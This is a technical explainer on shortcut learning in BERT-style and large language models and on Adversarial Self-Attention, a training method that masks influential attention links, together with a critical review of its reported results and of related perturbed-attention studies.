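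The three cues that affected only BERT all suggest contradiction. One is present when one sentence has a word such as "all" and the other a word such as "none". The cue with the strongest statistical link to a label pairs "always" or a similar word in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. It failed the causal test on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. They cite a 2022 paper by Srikanth and Rudinger, who argue that inference models can ignore context but don't. The general point is sound, but this cue is a doubtful example of it. Removing the cue lowered the probability of the label it suggests by 7.4 points on average, almost as much as removing negation did. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to detect the effect.

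For sentiment, the procedure found no cues that BERT was using. It identified ten sets of opinion words, such as "superb" and "excellent", in each of two review datasets, SST-2 and IMDB. Five sets on SST-2 and eight on IMDB had enough examples to test, and removing them changed BERT's predictions by less than one point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express the sentiment that the task measures.

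This result is limited evidence about keywords such as "smile". An edit that removes "superb" but keeps the review positive has to leave or add other positive wording, so a model that only counts positive words would still answer correctly. The experiment also used one training run of one model, and none of the ten sets consisted of names like "Spielberg".

On CivilComments, the dataset of online comments, both models used all ten cues. In one run of BERT, removing the names of racial, religious or other groups lowered the probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 points, and removing insults such as "idiot" lowered it by 67, the most of any cue. But insults are relevant to toxicity, much as "smile" is relevant to sentiment. The causal test can show that a model uses a word, but a person still has to decide whether the word is spurious.

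Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge further limits. The rewrites often remove several cues at once, so the measured effect of one cue is an upper bound. Their rules can't describe a shortcut based on topic or style. In a manual check of 100 rewrites, six had changed the correct label.

They also used the rules to divide the training data into balanced groups and retrain the models. The best method raised BERT's HANS score from about 52% to 65%. That method's HANS scores had a standard deviation of 4.4 points over three runs, so a difference of two or three points between training methods may be due to chance.

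### Shortcuts that have weakened with scale

The word-overlap shortcut has weakened the most. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, RoBERTa-base scored 74.5% on HANS, 22 points more than BERT-base, which was pre-trained on a much smaller corpus. Large language models, which people prompt instead of fine-tuning for each task, have mostly overcome the simplest form of this shortcut.

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), Yuan, Zhao and colleagues tested such models on HANS and on altered versions of MultiNLI. The table shows how often the models correctly rejected entailment on HANS when the prompt contained instructions but no examples. The BERT row repeats McCoy and colleagues' results.

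| Model | Ordinary MultiNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |
| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 100% | 73.5% | 80.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2% | 97.7% | 48.6% | 47.2% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 54.3% | 42.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 57.7% | 40.7% | 53.8% | 34.9% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 62.2% | 89.2% | 48.3% | 40.1% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 74.5% | 96.8% | 39.9% | 11.1% |

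GPT-4, Gemini-Pro and both LLaMA3 models usually answered correctly when the hypothesis rearranged the premise's words. They did worse when the hypothesis was an intact piece of the premise, such as "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran". These models are old by 2026 standards, so the figures indicate the direction of change but not how well current systems perform.

Besides being smaller, BERT had been fine-tuned on MultiNLI, where overlap usually means entailment, while the larger models were given only instructions. When Yuan and colleagues added three MultiNLI examples to the prompt, LLaMA2-Chat-70B's accuracy on the overlap pairs fell from 40.7% to 3.6%, and it answered "entailment" to nearly everything in HANS. GPT-4 stayed above 99% on the same pairs. At least for the weaker models, part of the improvement since BERT may therefore come from how people use them.

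Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts, but their results are mixed. LLaMA3-70B did much worse than LLaMA3-8B on the constituent pairs, but LLaMA2-Chat-70B beat the 7B version on both the subsequence and constituent pairs when the prompt had no examples. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024), a survey of other studies, also reports that greater size doesn't reduce shortcut learning. One explanation it gives is that larger models are better at learning new patterns from examples in a prompt, including misleading ones. This fits the collapse of LLaMA2-Chat-70B but can't explain failures when the prompt has no examples.

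Chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model reason in steps before answering, often helped. It raised GPT-4's accuracy on the constituent pairs from 80% to 94% but lowered it on the subsequence pairs from 73.5% to 61.3%. LLaMA3-70B improved from 11.1% to 71.6% on constituent pairs without entailment but fell from 83.9% to 48.5% on those with entailment. Much of its apparent gain came from answering "entailment" less often, not from telling the two kinds of pair apart.

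### Shortcuts that persist

Better pre-training has not stopped models from associating group names with toxicity. Ravuru and Srivastava divided the CivilComments test data by label and by the group mentioned. On the combination where each model did worst, RoBERTa scored 55.7% and BERT 59.0%, although RoBERTa did better than BERT on HANS. This may be because richer knowledge of grammar helps a model distinguish word overlap from entailment but doesn't reduce its reliance on correlations between group names and labels.

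Negation also still caused errors in models from 2024. Yuan and colleagues added an irrelevant true statement, such as "and green is not red", to the end of each hypothesis. The correct label stayed the same, but GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%, and it predicted "contradiction" more often, as a model using a negation shortcut would. With chain-of-thought prompting, it still scored only 58.3%.

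Another of their tests, a rough control for the odd wording, repeated phrases without negation, such as "red is red", five times in the premise or hypothesis. GPT-4 scored 67.4%, so strange text alone can lower its score by about 18 points, more than half of the 31-point fall in the negation test. The added words differ in length and position between the two tests, so the remaining 13 points are only a loose estimate of the effect of negation. On SST-2, adding the same kind of statement lowered GPT-4's score by less than three points, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the task.

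Prompting has also created new kinds of shortcuts. Song and colleagues distinguish acquired shortcuts, which a model picks up from the examples in its prompt, from instinctive ones, which it brings from earlier training. If every example that mentions flowers has a positive label, a model may acquire the rule that any text mentioning flowers is positive. Instinctive shortcuts include a preference for common labels or for answer options in a certain position. In one study they describe, GPT-4 decoded messages with shifted letters at least half the time when the shift was 1, 3 or 13, the most common choices, but less than 3% of the time for any other shift. Fine-tuning BERT on a task can overwrite such preferences, but prompting leaves a model's parameters unchanged, so the preferences carry over to every task.

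Research from 2025 extended the evidence to newer models, though much of it is indirect. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* reports that language models rely on correlations between a sentence's grammatical pattern and its subject area, and that people can exploit this to get around a model's refusals. The researchers call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they couldn't confirm that either model had trained on the dataset with the correlation. They did not test reasoning models. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct did best on the inference datasets with the most word overlap. This suggests that overlap still matters, but sentence length varied along with it, and no experiment changed overlap alone.

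*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) applies a form of partial-input test to more recent systems. The researchers deleted the nouns or the verbs from inference examples and measured how much of each model's accuracy above chance remained. On MultiNLI without nouns, a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base kept 72% of its above-chance accuracy, Qwen3.8-27B 63%, GPT-4o 56% and Grok 4.7, a reasoning model, 43%. Qwen3.8-27B's 63% corresponds to about 68% accuracy on a task where guessing gives 33%. Size made little difference for OLMo 3, which kept 68% with 7 billion parameters and 70% with 32 billion.

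Newer models do not always depend less on the remaining words. On RTE, RoBERTa kept only 19% of its above-chance accuracy without nouns, compared with 40% for Qwen3.8-27B and 48% for GPT-4o. Every large language model kept a smaller share on ANLI, a harder inference dataset, than on MultiNLI. The shares on ANLI ranged from 14% to 38%, though Grok 4.7, which kept the most, was only five points below its MultiNLI figure. Like any partial-input result, these figures show that the models can often get the label from an incomplete example, not that they ignore the nouns when they have them. Memorisation could also explain the results on older benchmarks. MultiNLI has been public since 2017, and a model that has memorised some of its examples could recognise them and recall the labels even without the nouns.

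## The case for adversarial attention: how the method works

Adversarial Self-Attention (ASA) acts during training, while a model is still learning which words to rely on. Wu and colleagues start from the problem that a model can predict a label from a few keywords. In a Transformer, a keyword affects other tokens through attention links. They argue that if training keeps blocking the most influential links, the model will rely less on specific keywords and more on the broader meaning of the sentence.

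Developers had already tried to improve attention by adding a fixed, hand-designed matrix to the attention scores before the softmax. One such matrix lets each word attend only to its neighbours, and another only to words it is grammatically connected to. These matrices can help, but someone has to know which one suits the task. A limit on distance does little harm in a short phrase like "a smile on your face", but in a long review it could separate "never" from the "smile" it negates. In natural language inference, it could stop words in the hypothesis from attending to the premise.

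Adversarial self-attention (ASA) replaces the hand-made bias with an attention mask that a trainable adversary generates for each input. The adversary is trained to find the attention links whose removal changes the model's prediction most, and it needs no list of opinion words or grammatical analysis. Attention dropout, the subject of *Not All Attention Is All You Need* (2021), also removes links during training, but its standard form selects them at random.

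### One training step

For each batch of labelled sentences, fine-tuning with ASA goes through these steps:

1. The model classifies each sentence with ordinary self-attention. This gives the plain prediction.
2. In a second pass, every layer multiplies its hidden states, the vectors that enter the layer, by two extra learned matrices. The results are a second set of queries and keys, separate from those that the layer uses for attention.
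3. The dot product of these queries and keys gives the adversary's score for every pair of tokens.
4. The Gumbel-softmax trick turns each score into a decision to keep the link or hide it.
5. The layer adds the resulting mask to its ordinary attention scores. After the last layer, the model makes a second prediction, the masked one.
6. A consistency loss measures how far the masked prediction is from the plain one. A single backward pass then updates the model to reduce this difference and the adversary to increase it.

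The two extra matrices in each layer are the adversary's only parameters. If they are as large as the ordinary query and key matrices, they add about 14 million parameters to BERT-base's 110 million during training.

The adversary has the same form as the part of self-attention that computes the scores. Self-attention uses queries and keys to determine how much weight one token gives another, and the adversary uses its own to determine whether that link is masked. Both compute their queries and keys from the hidden states, so the adversary's decision about "smile" can depend on the words around it. From the second layer up, the hidden states in the masked pass already reflect the links masked in lower layers.

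### Turning scores into a mask

The five words of "a smile on your face" have 25 links between them in one layer, leaving out the CLS token. Each link can be open or closed, so there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible masks for that layer alone. Trying them one by one is impractical, so the adversary has to learn from gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss.

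The adversary is hard to train with gradients because the mask either keeps or removes each link. If the adversary kept every link with a score above zero, a small change in a score would almost never change the mask. The gradient would then be zero nearly everywhere, and the adversary would learn nothing.

The Gumbel-softmax trick gets around this by putting a smooth function behind the yes-or-no decision. For a choice between keeping and hiding a link, it computes

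m = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s + g)/T))

where s is the score for keeping the link, g is random noise (the difference between two draws from the Gumbel distribution) and T is a setting called the temperature. The value m lies between 0 and 1. In a common version of the trick, the network rounds m to 0 or 1 when it makes its prediction but uses the slope of the unrounded m when it computes gradients.

If a link has a score of 1, the temperature is 1 and the noise is −1.5, then m is 0.38, which rounds to 0, so the link is hidden. But the slope of m there is 0.24, so the adversary still receives a gradient and can adjust the score. At a temperature of 0.1, the same score and noise give an m of 0.007, which is much closer to a yes-or-no decision, but the slope is only 0.07. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the forward pass more accurate but the gradients in the backward pass less useful.

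The noise also makes the mask partly random. A link with a score of 1 stays open about 73% of the time, and one with a score of 3 about 95% of the time. The same sentence can therefore get different masks on different passes through the data, even if the adversary's parameters haven't changed.

### The smile example

In the earlier masking example, now with rounder invented weights, the word "on" gives 0.5 of its attention to "smile" in the plain pass, 0.2 to "your" and 0.1 to each of the other three words. Hiding the link to "smile" doubles the remaining weights, so "your" gets 0.4 and each of the other three gets 0.2. "Your" now has the largest weight, although it does not indicate sentiment. The mask only removes a link and keeps the remaining weights in the same proportions, so it does not direct attention to informative words.

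Suppose one entry of each value vector records how positive the word is, with 4 for "smile", 1 for "face" and 0 for the rest. Then "on" receives 0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.1 in the plain pass and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 in the masked pass. Later layers carry this difference to the CLS token, which the model uses to predict the label.

Suppose the plain prediction is 0.9 positive and 0.1 negative, and the masked prediction is 0.6 positive and 0.4 negative. The consistency loss is the KL divergence between them, about 0.23.

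If hiding the link from "on" to "a" moved the prediction only from 0.9 to 0.89, the divergence would be about 0.0005. The adversary therefore learns to give the link to "smile" the lower score. Its training signal measures only how much the prediction moves, not whether "smile" is relevant to sentiment or spurious.

### The fine-tuning loss and the meaning of tau

An adversary that only had to maximise this divergence could hide every link that mattered. The masked prediction would then come from a sentence with most of its context missing, and the model could learn little from trying to match it. In embedding-level adversarial training, the limit ε on the size of the perturbation prevents this. ASA uses a penalty instead. Up to a constant weight on the consistency term, fine-tuning looks for

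min over θ of max over η of D[y, p(y | x, θ)] + D[p(y | x, θ), p(y | x, μ(x, η), θ)] + τ‖μ(x, η)‖

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, η for the adversary's, and μ(x, η) for the mask that the adversary produces for input x. The first term is the usual cross-entropy between the correct label and the plain prediction. The second is the consistency loss. The third measures the size of the mask, and the setting τ (tau) controls how much this term counts.

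The third term is confusing because the paper uses two conventions for the mask. Wu and colleagues define its entries as 0 for an open link and minus infinity for a hidden one, as the softmax requires. But with those entries, hiding a single link would make the size of the mask infinite. The penalty requires a mask of ones and zeros, and the formula doesn't show which of them means "hidden".

The third term works as a penalty on masking only if 1 means a kept link. Each hidden link then reduces the term by τ, so hiding a link raises the whole expression only if it increases the divergence by more than τ. A lower τ therefore leads to more masking. If 1 meant a hidden link, the term would grow with every link the adversary hid, and maximising the expression would encourage it to hide everything.

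The next table shows the effect with four invented masks for one sentence. For simplicity, the penalty is τ times the number of hidden links, and the table gives the divergence minus this penalty. The adversary would choose the mask with the highest value in each column.

| Links hidden | Masked probability of "positive" | Divergence | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
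| 0 | 0.90 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.23 | −0.07 | **0.03** | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.00 | **0.20** | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.59 | −5.41 | −3.41 | −1.41 | **0.39** |

At τ = 0.3, the adversary hides no links in this sentence. As τ falls, it hides one link, then two, then most of them. These values of τ would change if an implementation averaged the penalty over the links instead of counting them, but the adversary would still hide more links as τ fell.

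The best value of τ may also change during training. As the model learns to keep its prediction steady under masking, hiding any one link produces less divergence, but if τ is fixed, the penalty for hiding that link stays at τ. The adversary should then hide fewer links unless it finds new ones that matter more.

### Training both sides in one backward pass

The model is trained to minimize the objective, while the adversary is trained to maximize it. An obvious way to do this is to alternate between them, improving the adversary while the model is held fixed, then updating the model against the improved adversary. Embedding-level methods such as FreeLB do something similar, using extra gradient steps to find a perturbation for each batch before updating the model.

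ASA uses gradient reversal to avoid training the model and the adversary in turns. Researchers first used this technique to train networks to work across different kinds of data. A gradient reversal layer leaves its input unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −1 in the backward pass. With this layer between the adversary and the attention scores, one optimiser can train both at once. Its updates change the model's parameters to lower the loss and the adversary's parameters, which receive the reversed gradient, to raise it.

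The smile example shows how τ affects whether the adversary hides a link. The mask entry m for the link from "on" to "smile" is 1 if the link is kept and 0 if it is hidden. Moving m from 1 to 0 raises the divergence by 0.23, so the slope of the divergence with respect to m is roughly −0.23. The penalty adds τ to this slope. With τ = 0.1, the total is −0.13, so ordinary training would increase m to lower the loss. Gradient reversal makes the adversary reduce m instead, so the link becomes more likely to be hidden. With τ = 0.3, the total is +0.07, and the reversed gradient makes the link more likely to be kept.

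The adversary computes its scores from the model's hidden states, so its reversed gradient could flow back into the model. Part of each update would then change the hidden states in a way that helps the adversary. To prevent this, an implementation has to stop the gradient before it reaches the hidden states or reverse it a second time.

The single backward pass also has a drawback. It updates the model and the adversary together, so the adversary never finishes its search before the model changes. The mask at each step reflects only what the adversary has learned so far and may not be the worst mask for that sentence. The adversary also shares its parameters across all sentences, whereas FreeLB computes a new perturbation for each one. This makes ASA's search coarser, but it also lets the adversary apply what it learns from one sentence to the next.

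### What the model learns from the masked prediction

In the smile example, the model can reduce the consistency loss by raising the masked prediction from 0.6 towards 0.9, which is what Wu and colleagues want. The other words carry little sentiment individually, but "a" and "on your face" together could suggest a phrase about someone's expression, and a full review would provide more context. The model could also get information about "smile" through an unmasked link, because the word stays in the sentence.

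A third way to lower the loss is to make the plain prediction less confident. With a plain prediction of 0.9 and a masked one of 0.6, the cross-entropy is 0.11 and the divergence 0.23, which add up to 0.33 before rounding. Lowering the plain prediction to 0.83 while the masked one stays at 0.6 reduces the total to 0.31. This applies only if training lets the gradient of the consistency loss pass through the plain prediction instead of treating that prediction as a fixed target. In that case, ASA also discourages confident predictions, much like the penalty on large output scores that Pezeshki and colleagues used against gradient starvation. This effect could improve robustness without changing which words the model uses.

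The consistency loss also does not use the correct label. For example, a model might give "the jokes never raise a smile" a 0.9 probability of being positive because of the last word. If hiding links to "smile" lowers this to 0.6, the masked prediction is closer to the truth, but the loss pulls it back up towards the wrong answer.

Cross-entropy works against this, and its signal is stronger here. Measured at the model's output score, as in the earlier example of gradient starvation, the cross-entropy error signal is 0.9. The consistency loss has a signal of 0.3 on the masked prediction, which is the difference between the two probabilities. Once cross-entropy has corrected the plain prediction, the consistency loss starts to support the right answer. But if the training set has few sentences like this one, cross-entropy may never correct the rule, and the consistency loss will mostly teach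 the model to reach the same labels from more of the sentence.

### The pre-training loss

Since the consistency loss needs no labels, ASA can also work during pre-training, when BERT learns from ordinary text. Pre-training then uses both the attention mask and the mask tokens that replace missing words.

Suppose pre-training replaces "smile" in "a smile on your face" with the mask token. In the plain pass, the model gives a probability of 0.6 to "smile", 0.3 to "look" and 0.1 to "scar" (this example ignores the rest of the vocabulary). The adversary then hides the link from the mask token to "face", which changes the probabilities to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, a divergence of about 0.22. Here the adversary searches for the context words that most affect the prediction of a missing word, rather than of a sentiment label.

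Again up to constant weights, the pre-training objective is

min over θ of max over η of L_MLM + Σᵢ D[p(yᵢ | x, θ), p(yᵢ | x, μ(x, η), θ)] + D[c(x, θ), c(x, μ(x, η), θ)] + τ‖μ(x, η)‖

L_MLM is the usual cross-entropy for predicting the missing words. The sum is the token-level consistency loss, which compares the plain and masked predictions for each word yᵢ. The next term does the same for c, the model's output at the CLS token. The penalty means the same as in fine-tuning.

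The CLS term matters because a classifier uses only the final CLS vector, while predicting missing words trains the vectors at other positions. Without it, a model could learn to predict words steadily under masking while its CLS vector still changed a great deal. The term trains the model to keep that vector steady too.

Pre-training has no task labels, so the adversary can't target keywords that correlate with them. It may still hide links to a name like "Spielberg", because the name is a useful clue to nearby words such as "directed". This could make a later sentiment classifier less likely to treat the name as positive, depending on how fine-tuning uses the pre-trained vectors. Wu and colleagues test ASA in both pre-training and fine-tuning, and for pre-training they compare it with ordinary training that runs for more steps.

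### At test time

The adversary is used only during training. The first term of the fine-tuning loss trains the model to classify sentences with ordinary attention, so the finished model doesn't need the two extra matrices in each layer or the random noise. Without them, it has the same architecture as any other BERT classifier and needs no more computation to label a sentence. Attention to "smile" is no longer blocked, and the model can rely on the word as heavily as its trained parameters allow.

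## The case for adversarial attention: results in fine-tuning and pre-training

Wu and colleagues tested ASA at both stages of training. In one set of experiments, they fine-tuned existing pre-trained models with ASA. In another, they continued BERT's pre-training with ASA, then fine-tuned the model without it. ASA raised average scores in both. Most gains were between about half a point and two and a half points, and the largest was six.

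### The ten datasets

The tests cover ten datasets. Seven are ordinary benchmarks, and the last three in the table are harder sets that Wu and colleagues used to measure robustness.

| Dataset | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| SST-2 | Label a film-review sentence positive or negative |
| MultiNLI | Decide whether a premise entails, contradicts or leaves open a hypothesis |
| QNLI | Decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question |
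| QQP | Decide whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing |
| STS-B | Rate how similar two sentences are in meaning |
| WNUT-17 | Find names in social-media text, many of them rare or new |
| DREAM | Answer multiple-choice questions about a dialogue |
| ANLI | The same task as MultiNLI, with examples that people wrote to fool models |
| PAWS-QQP | The same task as QQP, with pairs that share most of their words |
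| HellaSwag | Choose the most plausible of four continuations of a passage |

Wu and colleagues repeated their training runs with different random seeds and reported averages with a measure of spread. A seed determines the random parts of training, such as the starting values of the new output layer and the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can score differently, so a single run of each method isn't enough to show that one is better.

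### Results in fine-tuning

ASA raised BERT-base's average over the seven ordinary benchmarks from 76.4 to 77.6 and RoBERTa-base's from 79.7 to 81.0. RoBERTa-base gained slightly more even though its better pre-training had already put it 3.3 points ahead, so ASA seems to add something that longer pre-training on more text doesn't provide. Better pre-training still helped far more than ASA, since RoBERTa-base without ASA beat BERT-base with it by 2.1 points.

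These averages combine different kinds of score. The STS-B score, for example, is the correlation between a model's ratings and people's, while the SST-2 score is the percentage of labels the model gets right. A gain of 1.2 points therefore doesn't mean the model got another 1.2% of examples right.

The next table gives the results on the harder sets. DeBERTa-large is a much bigger model than BERT-base.

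| Dataset | BERT-base, plain | BERT-base with ASA | Gain for BERT-base | Gain for DeBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 48.0 | 50.4 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| PAWS-QQP | 81.7 | 87.7 | 6.0 | 0.3 |
| HellaSwag | 39.7 | 40.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

ASA's strongest result in fine-tuning is on PAWS-QQP, where BERT's error rate fell from 18.3% to 12.3%, a reduction of about a third. Word order matters a lot in this dataset, so we would expect a better score if ASA made BERT use more of the sentence.

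But the plain score of 81.7% is far above the 36.1% that Tu and colleagues measured for a BERT-base trained only on the ordinary Quora pairs, so Wu and colleagues' models had almost certainly trained on PAWS pairs too. If so, ASA helped BERT learn from counterexamples it had seen, which is easier than overcoming a shortcut that the training data never contradict. None of the three harder sets isolates reliance on a single keyword either.

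On HellaSwag, BERT-base gained much less, only 1.1 points, and its score remained closer to the 25% expected from guessing than to a good score. These figures come from the development set, which researchers commonly use to choose training settings. If Wu and colleagues used it to choose any of ASA's settings, the reported gain may be slightly too high.

For DeBERTa-large, the question is whether the gains are larger than chance variation. Suppose we train a model five times with each method and the scores have a standard deviation of s in both cases. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then

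s × √(2/5) ≈ 0.63s

A common rule of thumb is to take a difference seriously if it is at least twice its standard error. For DeBERTa-large's gains to pass this test, s could be at most about 0.24 points for the gain of 0.3 on PAWS-QQP, 0.47 for the gain of 0.6 on ANLI, and 0.87 for the gain of 1.1 on HellaSwag. BERT-base's gain of 6.0 would pass even if s were 4.7. The smaller models therefore provide much stronger evidence for ASA, and the gains of 0.3 and 0.6 would be weak evidence even if training were fairly stable.

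The drop from 6.0 points to 0.3 on PAWS-QQP has at least two possible explanations. A stronger model makes fewer errors, so there are fewer for any method to correct. DeBERTa may also represent word order well already, since it computes attention from separate vectors for content and position. In either case, we can't assume that ASA would help a much larger or newer model as much as it helped BERT-base.

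In the abstract, Wu and colleagues claim that fine-tuning with ASA beats plain fine-tuning "by a large margin" in both generalisation and robustness. The claim fits the BERT-base result on PAWS-QQP, but it overstates the gains of 1.2 and 1.3 points on the ordinary benchmarks and the results for DeBERTa-large. As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication, so all the scores for ASA come from the team that designed it.

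### Results in continued pre-training

In the second set of experiments, Wu and colleagues trained two copies of the published BERT-base for another 20,000 steps each on Wikipedia text, one with ASA and the other with ordinary pre-training. They then fine-tuned both copies without ASA. The copy pre-trained with ASA averaged 77.5, compared with 76.5 for the other.

The matched copy matters because extra pre-training alone might have raised the average. It hardly did, since the original BERT-base had averaged 76.4, so nearly all of the improvement came from the change in training method. That improvement was almost as large as the one from using ASA in fine-tuning, which had raised the average to 77.6.

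The pre-training experiment shows a lasting effect more clearly than the fine-tuning results do. The models learned their tasks without an adversary, so any benefit had to come from BERT's pre-trained parameters. But the experiment provides weaker evidence about keywords, because the adversary had no task labels.

Part of the difference between the two copies comes from a loss in the plain one. The table shows what happened on DREAM.

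| Pre-training | DREAM score | Change from the original BERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| Original BERT-base | 62.9 | – |
| 20,000 more plain steps | 61.2 | −1.7 |
| 20,000 more steps with ASA | 63.3 | +0.4 |

On DREAM, ASA leads plain continuation by 2.1 points, but 1.7 of those points come from the plain copy's score falling from 62.9. The reason for the fall is unclear. More training on Wikipedia, which contains very little dialogue, might make a model worse at reading conversations, or the fall might be partly due to chance. If the plain copy had stayed at 62.9, ASA's lead in the seven-task average would have been about 0.8 points instead of 1.0. ASA's average lead on the other six datasets is also about 0.8, so the result doesn't depend on DREAM alone.

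The amount of extra training is uncertain because the paper's main text gives a batch size of 128 sequences, while its appendix gives 128 × 8. Over 20,000 steps, that comes to either 2.6 million or 20.5 million sequences. BERT's original pre-training used a million steps of 256 sequences, or 256 million sequences, so the continuation added either 1% or 8%.

In either case, this was continued pre-training, so BERT had already learned most of what it knew with ordinary attention. The experiment doesn't show whether a model that used ASA from its first step would end up better, or whether an adversary would interfere while the model was still learning basic grammar.

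### The cost of training

In Wu and colleagues' measurements, training with ASA took about twice as long as plain training on sequences of 512 tokens, the longest that BERT accepts, because each step includes a second, masked pass through the model. For long inputs, then, their results don't support their claim that ASA adds no training overhead. Doubling the training time is usually acceptable in fine-tuning, which takes little computation, but it would be a serious drawback in full pre-training.

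The extra time also complicates a fair comparison, because ASA uses more computation than plain training for the same number of steps. With equal computing time, plain training could run for up to twice as many steps. In the pre-training experiment, this would probably not close the gap, since the first 20,000 plain steps added only 0.1 points. It could matter more in fine-tuning, because longer training alone raised BERT's accuracy on HANS in Tu and colleagues' experiments. A developer might therefore get some of ASA's gain on a hard dataset just by training for longer.

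### The setting τ and the adversary's masks

The paper's main text gives the masking penalty τ as 0.3 for fine-tuning, but the appendix lists 0.5 for DREAM and WNUT-17. If the appendix is correct, training penalized the adversary more heavily for masking links on these two tasks than on the rest.

A setting that varies by task makes ASA harder to use, because a developer can't calculate the best τ in advance and may have to train several models to find it. It can also bias comparisons in ASA's favor if researchers report the best result from several values of τ but run plain training only once. Wu and colleagues examined the effect of τ on DREAM and HellaSwag, both multiple-choice tasks with fairly long inputs. Their results are weak evidence of how sensitive ASA is to τ on short sentences such as those in SST-2, where each word has fewer links and hiding one removes a larger share of the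 context.

They also measured how much the adversary masks in different layers and on different tasks. In the first layer, the vector at "smile" represents little more than that word and its position, so masking a link to it mainly hides the word. In higher layers, the same vector also contains information from the rest of the sentence, and other vectors contain information about "smile", so masking the link hides a mixture. The amount of masking therefore shows how strongly the adversary intervenes, but doesn't identify which keywords it hides.

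The most direct evidence about keywords comes from two attention maps, grids that show how much weight each token gives every other token. In the map for "a smile on your face", the mask moves weight from "smile" to other words. The second map concerns the word "oatmeal". Wu and colleagues offer both as examples of ASA weakening a dominant word so that the model can draw on others.

These maps are useful illustrations but weak evidence that ASA achieves its aim. Two examples can't show how often the adversary picks a keyword. The shift in weight is also partly automatic, since masking the links to "smile" would cause it even in an untrained model. A better test would switch the adversary off and compare, across many sentences, how much each word affects the predictions of models trained with and without ASA.

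### Earlier evidence from perturbed attention

Before ASA, Kitada and Iyatomi (2021) tried to improve language models by training them against worst-case changes to attention. *Attention Meets Perturbations* used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each word. A single attention step then scores each word, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and takes the weighted average of the vectors. BERT, by contrast, has a weight for every pair of tokens in each head of each layer.

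Their method changes the attention scores by a small amount instead of switching links off. It first computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to the scores, which shows how to change them to do the most damage. The perturbation is then

r = ε × g / ‖g‖

where ε sets its size. If there were only two words and the gradient were (3, 4), its length would be 5, so with ε = 1 the perturbation would be (0.6, 0.8). The model trains on the sum of two losses, one with the original scores and one with the perturbed scores. Both use the correct label, whereas ASA's consistency loss compares the model's two predictions with each other.

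In the invented scores used earlier for "a smile on your face", "smile" had a score of 2 and a weight of 0.56. Lowering its score by 1 reduces the weight to 0.32, while masking reduces it to zero.

Kitada and Iyatomi also tested a second version, which builds the perturbation from the differences between the words' scores. It scales these differences to a fixed length, so they have an effect even when the scores are close together. The table compares both versions with plain training, adversarial training on word embeddings, and random changes to attention. The figures are accuracies for bAbI and F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for the other datasets. bAbI consists of short artificial stories, and its second task requires a model to combine two facts.

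| Dataset | Plain | Adversarial embeddings | Random attention changes | Adversarial attention | Difference-based version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film reviews) | 79.27 | 79.61 | 81.90 | 81.72 | 82.20 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 88.77 | 89.65 | 89.79 | 90.00 | 90.21 |
| bAbI, task 2 | 45.10 | 79.50 | 80.60 | 82.30 | 85.40 |
| SNLI | 78.64 | 79.03 | 79.23 | 79.19 | 79.32 |
| MultiNLI | 60.26 | 60.72 | 60.97 | 61.17 | 61.34 |

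The difference-based version scored best or joint best on nine of the study's ten datasets. This supports the general idea behind ASA, that making attention harder to rely on during training can improve a model. It also suggests that attention is a better place to intervene than the word embeddings, at least in this type of network.

But the random changes did nearly as well. They achieved about two-thirds to nine-tenths of the best method's gain on every dataset where plain training left much room for improvement, and they beat the simpler adversarial method on SST and SNLI. The results table gives one score per method and no measure of spread, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

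Adversarial training had a clearer effect on the attention weights. Kitada and Iyatomi compared each word's attention weight with its gradient-based importance, which measures how much a small change to the word's embedding would affect the prediction. On SST, the correlation was 0.65 with plain training and 0.88 with the difference-based version of adversarial training. Random changes lowered it to 0.53, despite their good F1 score. Adversarial training therefore made attention a better guide to the words the model was using.

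Kitada and Iyatomi observed that their simpler adversarial method tended to concentrate attention on a few words, whereas Wu and colleagues intend ASA to make a model use more of the sentence. One explanation is that a model can resist small changes to its attention scores by widening the gaps between them, but a large score can't protect a link that a mask removes. The two methods may both improve accuracy while having opposite effects on attention. In Kitada and Iyatomi's recurrent network, each word's vector also contains information from neighbouring words, so attention to one position doesn't necessarily mean that the model has used only that word.

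Another experiment comes closer to masking. Performance on the validation data barely changed as ε varied from 0 to 30. If a perturbation of length 30 were spread evenly over an 18-word sentence, the average length in SST, each attention score would change by about 7. Lowering a word's score by 7 cuts its exponential to less than a thousandth of its original value, which almost masks the word. A model can apparently train well even when an adversary disturbs its attention that much.

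In *Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training*, Kitada and Iyatomi (2022) replaced the loss on perturbed examples with the KL divergence between the plain and perturbed predictions. This loss is very close to ASA's consistency loss. It needs no labels, so the model could also learn from unlabelled text. For SST they added 50,000 unlabelled sentences, about seven times the number of labelled ones.

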